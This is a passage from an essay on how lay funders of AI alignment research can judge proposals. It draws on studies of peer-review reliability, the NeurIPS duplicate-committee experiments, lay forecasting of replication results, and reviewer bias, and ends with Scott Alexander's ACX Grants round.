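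NIH usually assigns three reviewers to an application. For the overall score, which counts most in its decisions, Forscher and colleagues estimated that three reviewers have a reliability of only 0.2. Solving the formula for r gives the reliability of one reviewer:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.2 / (3 − 2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.077

With twelve reviewers, R is (12 × 0.077) / (1 + 11 × 0.077), or 0.5. Quadrupling the number of reviewers makes the reliability two and a half times as high, which brings it to what Forscher and colleagues considered a reasonable minimum. Few alignment funders could find twelve qualified reviewers for a proposal. Open Philanthropy had twelve for MIRI's work as a whole, but only a handful for most of the individual papers.

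Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.3. They agreed least about the significance of the research, where a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suggested that reviewers may judge investigators by counting their publications and grants, and different people counting the same things will get similar answers. That would make track record the most reliable criterion, but not necessarily the most accurate. The low agreement about significance is a problem for non-specialist funders, because significance is what they most need an expert to judge.

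Such low reliability limits how well scores can predict how the research turns out. An average score combines a part that reviewers share with a remainder that depends on who they happen to be. If the remainder is random, only the shared part can predict the outcome. With a reliability of 0.2, the shared part accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, so the scores can correlate with any outcome at no more than the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. For a single reviewer in this study, the limit is 0.28. The true correlation could be lower, even zero if reviewers agree mainly because they all admire the same universities.

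Scores with low reliability can still help a funder choose better proposals. If a funder supports the top tenth of a large pool, and what reviewers agree about is quality, choosing by perfect scores would yield proposals averaging 1.75 standard deviations above the pool's mean. Scores with a reliability of 0.2, like those from the three-reviewer process, would yield proposals averaging 0.78 standard deviations above it, which is less than half of the possible gain over choosing at random. A reliability of 0.5 would raise the average to 1.24.

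### What discussion does

The reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' study never met. At NIH, as at many funders, reviewers discuss applications before settling their scores, which might make the scores more accurate.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, set up four mock NIH panels with 42 experienced reviewers and gave them 25 real cancer research applications under false names. Not every panel received every application. In each panel, three assigned reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 before the meeting. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half for about 15 minutes per application, and every member scored them again. Of the reviewers who answered a survey afterwards, 78 per cent rated the meeting very similar or identical to a real one.

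The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all reviewers, alpha was 0.084 before discussion. The table lists agreement among members of one panel separately from agreement between the averages of different panels.

| Scores | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
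| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

The between-panel figure before discussion is about what the Spearman–Brown formula gives for averages of three such reviewers. The formula doesn't work for the scores after discussion, because the panel members had influenced one another and their errors were no longer independent. Otherwise, averaging the views of eight to twelve people should have brought the panels' final scores closer together. On a scale from 10 to 90, three panels gave one application final scores of 20, 29 and 50, while the fourth had ranked it too low to discuss.

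Recordings of the meetings show one way this happened. Reviewers often challenged or explained what a score meant, and each panel developed its own standard. In one panel, three reviewers gave an application a 4, and the chair remarked that this was very favorable considering the concerns they had raised. All three changed their score to a 5. Another panel gave the same application an average of 3. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported a correlation of 0.94 between the time a panel spent discussing what scores meant and how much its scores converged, but with four panels this is only suggestive.

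The evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels is also weak. It comes from the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, and the increase was of borderline statistical significance. There is stronger evidence that discussion doesn't improve agreement between panels. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and it also found that discussion did not improve reliability.

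*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) examined 43 reviewers' assessments of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how many weaknesses it took to lower a score. Elizabeth Pier told UW–Madison that each reviewer was consistent, but that one person's 2 could describe the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses as another's 4. A funder could correct for some of this by reading the comments, as the National Science Foundation's staff did, but a non-specialist may not know which weaknesses are serious.

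Pier also asked whether reviewers would do better not to meet. Meetings let a reviewer who has noticed that a proof is wrong tell the others, an advantage that agreement statistics don't measure. But a funder who wants to know how much its experts agree independently has to collect their scores before they talk or, as at ARM Fund, read each other's assessments.

### Good proposals and very good ones

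NIH eventually funded every application in both of these American experiments, at least in revised form. The reviewers therefore never saw the worst applications NIH receives, which greatly affects the statistics.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between proposals. That share falls when the proposals are more alike, even if the reviewers are just as good, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose that in a full pool of applications the variance in quality is 1 and the variance of one reviewer's errors is 1.5. The reliability is 1 / 2.5, or 0.4. If quality follows a bell curve, its variance among the best fifth of the proposals is only about 0.22, so the reliability there falls to 0.22 / 1.72, or about 0.13.

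In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee estimated reviewer reliability from real scores for 72 applications to a biomedical programme. The American Institute of Biological Sciences organised the reviews, and three reviewers scored each application without a panel discussion. Across all 72 applications, the estimated reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 by one statistical method and 0.43 by another. Within small groups of top-scoring applications, the estimates were low and sometimes exactly zero, partly because a dozen or so similar proposals provide too little information to estimate reliability.

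They concluded that an estimate of zero agreement about the strongest proposals is fairly plausible even when reviewers agree somewhat over the full range. Such an estimate therefore doesn't show that reviewers can't recognise weak proposals, which is a good reason not to treat Pier and colleagues' study as proof that grant review is random. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three reviewers' scores in the biomedical programme would have a reliability of about 0.64 to 0.69 over the full range, more than three times the figure in the experiment with 412 scientists.

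Evidence from larger pools is more encouraging. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Individual reviewers' stable tendencies explained only about 3 per cent of the disagreement, so replacing a few erratic reviewers would achieve little. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

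*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European Union research programme, describes agreement among reviewers as generally very high. But reviewers can give similar scores and still rank proposals differently, which matters to a funder with money for only one proposal in ten. If reviewers give every proposal between 88 and 92 points out of 100, their scores never differ by more than four points, but their rankings may have nothing in common.

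*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82 per cent of the time for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for top-scoring ones. Chance explains some of this gap, because when most scores fall below the funding line, two reviewers will often both reject an application even if they judge it differently. Still, a funder who receives many weak proposals can expect experts to reject them fairly consistently, but should expect much less help in choosing among the rest. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers first score all the applications and later compare only the best. Some funders have responded to the disagreement by drawing lots among the strong applications.

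### Whether scores predict results

These experiments don't show whether the reviewers are right. Testing that requires comparing their scores with what the research later produced, and the largest attempts have used NIH grants.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) linked the scores of more than 130,000 funded applications to the publications, citations and patents that followed. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints their paper with annotations for students. Scores one standard deviation worse were associated with about 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications, even after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. This suggests that reviewers learned something from the applications that a funder could not have learned from track records alone.

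Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data a year later in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, since applications with worse scores had little chance of funding by then. Within this group, the scores distinguished poorly between productive and unproductive grants.

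The two findings are compatible. With more than 100,000 grants, an analysis can clearly detect even a weak relationship, but that relationship may be of little use for comparing two applications. If the correlation between score and outcome were 0.1, the application with the better score would turn out better in about 53 of every 100 pairs. The second analysis also left out the weaker grants, and narrowing the range of scores in this way tends to make them look less predictive. Both analyses include only applications that NIH funded, so neither can show what the rejected ones would have achieved.

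Reviewers of the wider literature have mostly agreed with the sceptics. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a review in which Guthrie and colleagues call peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Citations are an especially doubtful measure of success for alignment funders, because a paper may be cited thousands of times for helping companies build more capable models.

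### Two committees at NeurIPS

Acceptance at a leading machine learning conference is a common credential in alignment, and non-specialist reviewers can check it in a minute. One of these conferences, NeurIPS, has measured how much acceptance depends on which committee reviews the paper.

In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26 per cent. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and the other committee rejected roughly half of those. This last figure is imprecise because so few papers were accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimated that a second committee would accept between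 38 and 64 per cent of the papers the first had accepted.

They also fitted a statistical model to the whole conference's scores. It divided each score into the quality that reviewers agreed on, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. Quality and particular opinion each made up about half of the variance left after removing harshness, which implies a reliability of 0.5 for a single reviewer. This is far higher than in the grant experiments, but probably too high. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, as on the mock NIH panels, and some of the resulting agreement could have been included in the model's estimate of quality.

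NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared two committees' decisions on 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23 per cent, compared with the 35 per cent expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. The other committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The results were in line with those from 2014, despite many complaints that the conference had become more arbitrary as it grew.

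Some of the disagreement was mild. The disagreement rate falls to 16 per cent if a committee that marked a paper as borderline counts as agreeing with one that decided the other way. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the papers on which the committees had split, the reviewers said the paper could have gone either way in 48 per cent of their answers and conceded that the other committee had been right in only 7 per cent. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so a funder who had seen only one set of reviews would have thought the matter clear.

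The two committees agreed least about which papers deserved talks. NeurIPS selects a small number of accepted papers for these, as "orals" or "spotlights". One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This was only 8 per cent better than chance, compared with 35 per cent better for ordinary acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues inferred that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. A funder should therefore be wary of treating a spotlight as much stronger evidence than acceptance, though committees also consider how many people would be interested when they choose talks.

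Nobody appears to have run a third experiment. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls the 2014 and 2021 experiments the only direct measurements, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning conference review, still uses them for calibration. Huang instead estimated how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another leading conference, using the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. The method separates each paper's quality from the noise in its scores, then simulates two committees. The estimated disagreement rate was 20 to 25 per cent, with no clear trend over time. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because when Huang tested the method on a group of papers from the 2021 experiment, it predicted 22 per cent disagreement, while the real committees had disagreed on 27 per cent.

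### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the papers had received. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' quality scores and later citations was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22. The most cited of these had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

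Part of this contrast is due to range restriction: the accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score, so they covered a narrower range of quality than the rejected ones. If scores and citations followed bell curves with an overall correlation of 0.3, the correlation would be about 0.22 among the bottom three-quarters and 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is lower still, but its standard error is also 0.05. The evidence that reviewers are especially bad at judging strong papers is therefore weaker than it first appears.

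Two other judgments the reviewers recorded predicted citations better than their quality scores did. Their yes-or-no answers on whether an accepted paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that confidence reflected how clearly the paper was written, and that readers are more likely to cite a paper they can follow. If they are right, clarity deserves some weight as a sign of future influence, and a non-specialist can partly judge it, but an influential paper can still be wrong.

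Famous rejections are less rigorous evidence for the same point. *Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track devoted to refutations, notes that NeurIPS 2014 rejected the paper on knowledge distillation, now a standard way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. A paper by Qi and colleagues on the safety training of language models won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025 after NeurIPS 2024 had rejected it, and its senior author said the key contributions had not changed significantly. Some reversals like these are inevitable when thousands of papers are submitted every year, and people remember the striking ones.

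Acceptance is still evidence of a paper's quality. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had accepted had a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15 per cent for a paper that the first committee had rejected. But one or two results can easily mislead a funder. Suppose that each paper by one researcher has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance and each paper by another has a 25 per cent chance. If both submit one paper, the better researcher will have more acceptances only 38 per cent of the time, and they will tie half the time. If both submit eight, the better researcher will have more acceptances 79 per cent of the time.

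Cortes and Lawrence similarly warned about judging people by their publications at leading conferences, particularly early in their careers. Many applicants for alignment grants are at that stage and have one or two papers. CVs don't list rejections, so a funder who sees one acceptance can't tell whether it came at the first attempt or the fourth.

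## Experiments comparing laypeople with specialists

When two qualified reviewers disagree about a proposal, a funder who can't follow the technical argument still has to decide which to believe. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had argued earlier that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agreed that laypeople usually lack those reasons, but pointed out that they can have other reasons for thinking one expert's case is better than another's.

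### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five things a novice might use to judge between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to judge directly, because they depend on what Goldman called esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't check. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thought this was some evidence of greater expertise, though he warned that quick and polished answers may only reflect practice at debating. Referees usually write separately, so a grant reviewer rarely sees them argue, but can send each referee the other's report. For example, one reviewer of MIRI's paper on delayed feedback cited an earlier result. If Open Philanthropy had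 sent that result to the other reviewer, even a lay reader could have seen whether that reviewer had an answer.

The agreement of other experts is easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose that any referee praises 80 per cent of strong proposals and 40 per cent of weak ones, and that a funder initially gives a proposal a 50 per cent chance of being strong. One favourable report raises the chance to 67 per cent, and a second, independent one raises it to 80 per cent. In general, the second report multiplies the odds by this ratio:

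P(second praises | first praises, strong) / P(second praises | first praises, weak)

If the second referee repeats the first one's opinion, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 67 per cent. Goldman showed that this can also be true of imperfect copying. A second referee who follows the first 40 per cent of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same for strong and weak proposals.

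A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If two independent referees praise a proposal and five others criticise it, but all five take their view from one adviser, the chance that the proposal is strong is still 57 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent if the five had judged independently. Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that people may choose carefully whom to follow, which would make having followers a sign of reliability. But a funder would need some evidence that people do choose this carefully. Many alignment researchers have trained or worked with one another, so it is worth asking how each referee formed an opinion before counting it.

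Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treated a degree or professional qualification as a sign that established authorities agree with the holder about the basics of the field. That sign is informative in mathematics or machine learning, but alignment has few established authorities on which research will reduce risk. A doctorate in complexity theory is good evidence that someone can check the proof in a proposal about debate, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether the theorem matters.

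An expert's interests are among the easiest things for an outsider to find out. Goldman cited a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of the reports sponsored by drug companies. A grant reviewer can ask whether a referee has worked with the applicant, competes for the same money or is employed by a company that would benefit. A bias that a whole field shares, such as exaggerating its results to outsiders to attract funding, is much harder to detect.

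Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. He meant a record of being right, which is narrower than the list of papers and grants that funders usually call a track record. He argued that novices can check such a record because a statement that only specialists can assess at one time may be open to everyone later. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse a century ahead, but anyone standing in the right place on that day can see whether the calculation was correct.

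Alignment researchers make few predictions that are easy to check. But an adviser can predict whether a training method will reduce a model's rate of deception in a planned experiment, and the funder can look up the result a few months later. The funder needs a fair number of such predictions to learn much about the adviser, because someone guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would get at least seven out of ten right 17 per cent of the time, and at least 14 out of 20 right about 6 per cent of the time.

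### Speaking the language

Goldman divided people into experts and novices, though he allowed for degrees of both. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described an intermediate case, which they called interactional expertise. This is the ability to talk competently about a specialism without being able to do the work, which takes contributory expertise. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with specialists.

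Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing their research. In a test reported in 2006, Collins and a physicist in the field answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins.

A programme officer who talks to alignment researchers every week may reach this level. They could put one referee's objection to another referee and recognise an evasive answer, which makes Goldman's first kind of evidence much more usable. Reaching this level takes a lot of time, though. Daniel Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, which is far more than most funders can spend on one grantee but far less than Collins spent among physicists. Applicants can also be fluent in a field without being able to do research in it. If specialists can mistake a fluent outsider for a colleague,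 a lay funder will certainly find it hard to tell the difference from conversation.

### Predicting which findings replicate

Non-specialists can approach a dispute between experts by assessing the experts or by assessing the issue itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the second approach extremely unpromising, since experts by definition have an advantage from their training. Several experiments have tested this approach by asking people without that training to predict research results, which measures validity and not just agreement.

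In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to read short descriptions of 27 well-known studies and say whether each finding would replicate. Other researchers had already tried to reproduce these findings with new data. One study tested whether people feel worse about their lives after comparing themselves with someone everybody respects. About half of the participants also learned how strongly the original data supported each finding, with a verbal explanation such as "moderate evidence".

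In the published version of *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), participants who read only descriptions of the studies were right 59 per cent of the time, and those who also learned the strength of the evidence were right 67 per cent. Fourteen of the 27 findings had replicated, so always answering yes would have scored 52 per cent.

The participants did much better when they agreed with one another. They largely agreed that ten findings would replicate, and nine did. They largely agreed that four would fail, and all four failed. They were split on the other 13, of which five replicated. The crowd's judgment was therefore informative for roughly half of the studies, and one could tell which half from how much the participants agreed. But the sample is small, and these figures combine the people who saw the strength of the evidence with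 those who didn't.

Hoogeveen and her co-authors had written the descriptions specifically for laypeople. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, instead showed 405 online workers the original abstracts and part of the methods sections of 89 psychology papers, and collected about 50 responses for each paper. The workers took the task seriously, with 92 per cent of the responses correctly stating how many people had taken part in the study. But their average prediction for every paper was that it would probably replicate, and only 36 of the 89 did. Their average predictions didn't rank the papers usefully either, as the rank correlation with the outcomes was −0.18, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

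The workers were more confident when an abstract was easier to understand, but they were no more accurate. When they said they had no idea what an abstract had found, they gave the finding a 61 per cent chance of replicating on average, and 52 per cent of those findings did. When they said the finding was very clear, they gave it a 74 per cent chance, and only 32 per cent replicated. The relationship between a paper's clarity and its failure to replicate could be due to chance, so it isn't a reason to distrust clear writing. But a lay reviewer who feels reassured after understanding a proposal may also be more confident without being more accurate.

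Expert summaries may not explain why lay judgment was useful in one experiment and useless in the other, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues note that more than half of the participants in the earlier experiment were first-year university students, while all of theirs were online workers. Their set of papers was also harder, and researchers who had predicted the outcomes of the same set were right only 58 per cent of the time.

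*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a third experiment, which compared beginners with more experienced participants. Nearly all the beginners were undergraduates. Most of the experienced participants were graduate students or researchers, and they scored almost twice as high on a quiz about statistics and research methods. Both groups discussed claims from early pandemic research with their peers and then gave final predictions, which could be checked against 29 replications. Quiz scores didn't predict accuracy. However, the experienced participants were not specialists in every subject, so the experiment tested general research training more than knowledge of a field.

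The table compares the predictions in the three experiments with a simple rule of always predicting the more common outcome. This is a demanding standard because participants didn't know which outcome was more common. The figure for Wang and colleagues is for the average prediction about each paper, and the other figures are for individuals.

| Experiment | Who predicted, and from what | Correct | Simple rule |
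|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogeveen and colleagues | Laypeople, from short descriptions | 59% | 52% |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues | Laypeople, also told the strength of the evidence | 67% | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | Online workers, from the original text | 40% | 60% |
| Marcoci and colleagues | Beginners, after discussion | 69% | 66% |
| Marcoci and colleagues | Experienced participants, after discussion | 61% | 66% |

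A forecast based only on the original study's p-value, a standard statistic that is lower when chance is a less plausible explanation of the data, was right 76 per cent of the time. Neither the beginners nor the experienced participants did clearly better than this simple rule, so the similarity between the two groups is less encouraging than it sounds. Hoogeveen's participants also did better when they knew how strong the evidence was. Together, these results suggest that a lay reviewer of early results should ask for the basic statistics and have someone explain them.

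Specialists can also do badly. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey in which experts predicted whether replications of five cancer studies in mice would find a statistically significant effect. The experts had published about 90 papers on average, but they were right only 30 per cent of the time, and none of the five findings replicated. Five studies are too few to say much about cancer experts in general, but these experts were too optimistic despite their many publications.

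### Forecasting a new experiment

A replication repeats earlier work, whereas a grant usually pays for something new. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, came closer to testing how well people judge new work. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Changing one paragraph of the instructions produced 18 versions of the task. Some versions offered money for each 100 points, while others used motives such as comparison with other workers. Forecasters saw the results of three versions and predicted the average number of points in the other 15.

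The forecasters included 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, as well as doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and 762 online workers. The average of the academics' forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual academics. Even the average of five academics' forecasts was much more accurate than a single forecast.

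Among the academics, full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and highly cited academics were no more accurate than others. Having written a paper on the motive in question made no difference either. The academics had expected the highly cited among them to do better, so a funder who followed Goldman's third kind of evidence and asked them whom to consult would have received bad advice.

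Whether laypeople did as well as academics depended on how DellaVigna and Pope measured accuracy. The academics were better at predicting the number of points. Many online workers guessed too low for every version, perhaps because the sliders on their screens started too far to the left. But someone who guesses 200 points too low every time can still put the versions in the right order. Undergraduates, business students and online workers ordered the versions about as well as the academics did, with an average rank correlation of around 0.4. A forecaster with that correlation would put roughly 64 of every 100 pairs of versions in the right order. When the forecasts within each group were averaged, the rank correlation was 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the academics.

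Ordering is closer to a funder's task, because someone choosing among proposals mainly needs to know which is best. But an alignment funder doesn't have 762 independent readers, and the result for a single reader was modest.

A record of correct forecasts was a better guide to accuracy than seniority. People who accurately predicted the effect of a simple payment also tended to be accurate about the other versions of the experiment, especially among the non-academics. DellaVigna and Pope used this measure, together with signs of effort and confidence, to select the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. This group beat the academics by 15 per cent on forecasts that were not used to select them. The result supports Goldman's preference for track records, provided that someone has checked the answers in the record.

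All of these forecasting results, apart from the mouse studies, come from social science, and they may not carry over to alignment work. The researchers could describe each hypothesis in a few plain sentences, and the hypotheses concerned human behaviour, which laypeople have watched all their lives. Nobody has comparable everyday experience of how a neural network changes during training. DellaVigna and Pope warned that experts might have more of an advantage in settings with more technical or institutional detail, or when they spend longer than a few minutes on a forecast.

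The results are most likely to apply to alignment work like the engineer's proposal to train a model on a flawed reward, because a lay reader can understand the question and the possible outcomes. They have almost no bearing on the mathematician's proposal on debate. Predicting the result is only part of judging either proposal, since an experiment can turn out as predicted and still not matter for safety.

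### An equation that meant nothing

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether readers are impressed by technical content they can't follow. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence describing a mathematical model, with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The symbols in the equation didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

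On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other. The effect depended on their training:

| Field of degree | Participants | Rating advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the last two figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. General experience of research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

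The average effect is small compared with the variation between readers (a standard deviation of 21 points), but it could easily change the order of two similar proposals. The finding comes from one experiment, which appears to have no published replication, and Eriksson acknowledged that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between the groups. He did cite a similar study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

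Alignment proposals often contain equations that serve a purpose, and a lay reviewer can't tell these from decorative ones by looking at them. The reviewer can ask the applicant to explain in words what each equation is for and what would change without it. A referee from the relevant field can then check the answer.

Specialists can mistake length for quality. In one experiment in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), researchers lengthened reviews of papers without adding anything useful, and asked other reviewers and the more senior meta-reviewers to rate them. The longer versions received an average score of 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Both groups of raters preferred the longer versions, which scored higher on every specific criterion, most of all on coverage. A funder deciding which of two referees to believe could make the same mistake by trusting the one who wrote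 more.

### Reviewers close to the work

If training protects readers against empty mathematics, a funder might want the referee whose own work is closest to the proposal, though that closeness affects more than what the referee knows.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a competition for medical research grants at a leading university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment matters because in ordinary peer review the best-known specialists may receive the best or most difficult proposals, which would make it impossible to separate the reviewer's effect on scores from the proposal's. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel ones.

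Evaluators whose own work is close to a proposal may be harsher because they see real problems that others miss, or because they apply an unreasonable standard to work like their own. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because that requires knowing how the projects turned out. Either way, comparing scores from different referees can be unfair. A proposal read by a specialist in debate may score lower than one read by a general machine learning researcher simply because of who read it. A funder can reduce this problem by having each referee read several proposals and asking how close each proposal is to the referee's own work.

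The lower scores for novel work particularly concern alignment funders looking for rare successes. Novel work may deserve lower scores on average, because more of it fails. But an average score hides the difference between a proposal that everyone finds mediocre and one that might be either worthless or very important.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li examined closeness between reviewers and applicants in a different way. Li linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that reviewed them, and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had previously cited the applicant's work. Permanent committee members had more influence than temporary ones, so Li could compare applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

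When more of an NIH committee's permanent members worked on topics related to an applicant's, the applicant was more likely to get funding than the quality of the application justified, which is evidence of bias in their favour. But committees were also better at distinguishing strong applications from weak ones in their members' own area. The benefit of this knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from the bias, so excluding every reviewer who worked on related topics would probably have made NIH's decisions somewhat worse.

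Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, while Li found that closeness to a reviewer helped applicants. The two studies measured closeness differently. Boudreau and colleagues compared a proposal's subject with the evaluator's own publications, whereas Li looked at whether a reviewer had cited the applicant. A researcher might judge proposals on a familiar topic harshly and still favour people whose work they already use. The NIH committees in Li's study also discussed applications, which gave close reviewers a chance to argue for the ones they liked.

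Both studies concern medical research, which has enough specialists for a funder to choose between reviewers whose work is close to the proposal and reviewers whose work is further from it. In alignment, the choice may be between one person who works on the problem and several who don't. Li's result is a reason to consult that person but not to let them decide alone. The funder can ask them for specific claims, such as whether an earlier paper already contains the theorem, and ask someone who works further from the problem to check those claims before relying on the specialist's overall recommendation.

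## ACX Grants: a lay funder with borrowed experts

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), needed specialists in many fields when he ran his first grant round at the end of 2021. He had set aside $250,000, outside donors added $1.3 million, and 656 people applied, according to *ACX Grants Results* (2021). He chose 38 projects, ranging from antibiotics to carbon taxes, and admitted that he had been far out of his depth.

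In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (2022), Alexander described trying to compare two requests for $60,000, one for computer simulations of possible antibiotics and the other for a professor's study of why gender norms differ between cultures. He found figures for deaths from resistant infections ranging from 30,000 to a million a year, but he couldn't tell whether the simulations had a 10 per cent chance of finding a drug or a 0.00001 per cent chance. Those two chances differ by a factor of a million, so a better death count would hardly have helped. He also knew that, by one charity evaluator's estimate, $60,000 spent on malaria nets would save about twelve lives.

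### A committee for biology

Organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, lent Alexander experts on global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future. They had no biologists readily available, so he formed a biology committee from a former girlfriend who worked in biotechnology, two of her friends, a commenter on his blog and a woman he had once met at a party.

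The committee was more qualified than this makes it sound. One member was a semi-professional biology grantmaker, and the commenter was a graduate student at Harvard. The woman from the party warned him that an obscure immune cell would cause a side effect the applicants weren't expecting, and that a little-known laboratory in Kazakhstan had already investigated another applicant's problem. Comments like these are more useful to a lay funder than a score alone, because another biologist can check them.

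The five evaluators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, while Alexander's own uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. If the ratings follow bell curves, two evaluators would put about 69 of every 100 pairs of proposals in the same order. Alexander and an evaluator would agree on about 55, compared with 50 by chance.

A correlation of 0.55 is about seven times the single-reviewer figure that Forscher and colleagues found for NIH applications, but the applicant pools differed too much for this to show that Alexander's acquaintances were better judges than NIH reviewers. The NIH applications all came from projects that eventually won funding, whereas Alexander's call was open to anyone who read his blog, and some applicants described an organisation they had no intention of founding. If quality followed a bell curve, the evaluators' correlation would fall to about 0.21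 among the best fifth of Alexander's pool, because those applications would differ less in quality.

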